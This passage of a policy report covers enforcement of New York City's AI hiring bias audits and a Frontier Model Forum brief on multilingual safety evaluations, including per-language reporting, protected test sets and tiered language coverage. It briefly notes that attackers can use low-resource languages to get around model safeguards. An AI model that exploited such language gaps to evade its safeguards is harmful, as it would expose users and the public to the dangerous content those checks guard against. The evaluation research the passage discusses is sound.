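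Compliance seems patchy. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the bias audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. That may be changing, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November 2026 to expect more aggressive enforcement from the responsible agency, which has more money and staff and a new head.

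### The industry's position

Neither the EU's rules nor New York's require a developer to publish the prompts used for a safety constraint, each group's share of those prompts, or the constraint's limit. The EU's AI Office can request a description of how the developer selected its data, but the public has to rely on what developers choose to disclose.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. The paper recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of as one overall score. It also recommends reporting how often human raters disagreed, checking AI judges separately in each language before relying on them, and having native speakers with expertise in the relevant risk write and grade the tests.

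The brief also notes that many multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so a model trained on the English version may already have an advantage in other languages, and this is hard to detect. The Forum therefore recommends using protected test sets and replacing prompts regularly. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, to show whether a failure comes from the model or from the filters around it.

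This advice would prevent several of the ways to pass described above, but it is only advice. It is about weapons and cyberattacks, and its main reason for testing in small languages is that attackers could use them to get around safeguards, so it focuses less on harmful answers to ordinary speakers of those languages.

Nobody can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, and a second group would get basic testing. Low-resource languages would get some research funding and a minimum level of safety, which the brief doesn't define. The number of speakers is one criterion for the top tier, so a language like D would probably end up in the lowest. The brief recommends covering more languages when testing for attempts to break safeguards, because an attacker can choose any language.

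The brief lists disclosure as an area for future work. The Forum wants standard norms for developers to explain their methods and publish aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. If aggregate results can still include a breakdown by language, outsiders could compare groups. But the proposed norms concern evaluations, so they would not reveal which prompts a developer averaged over in training.
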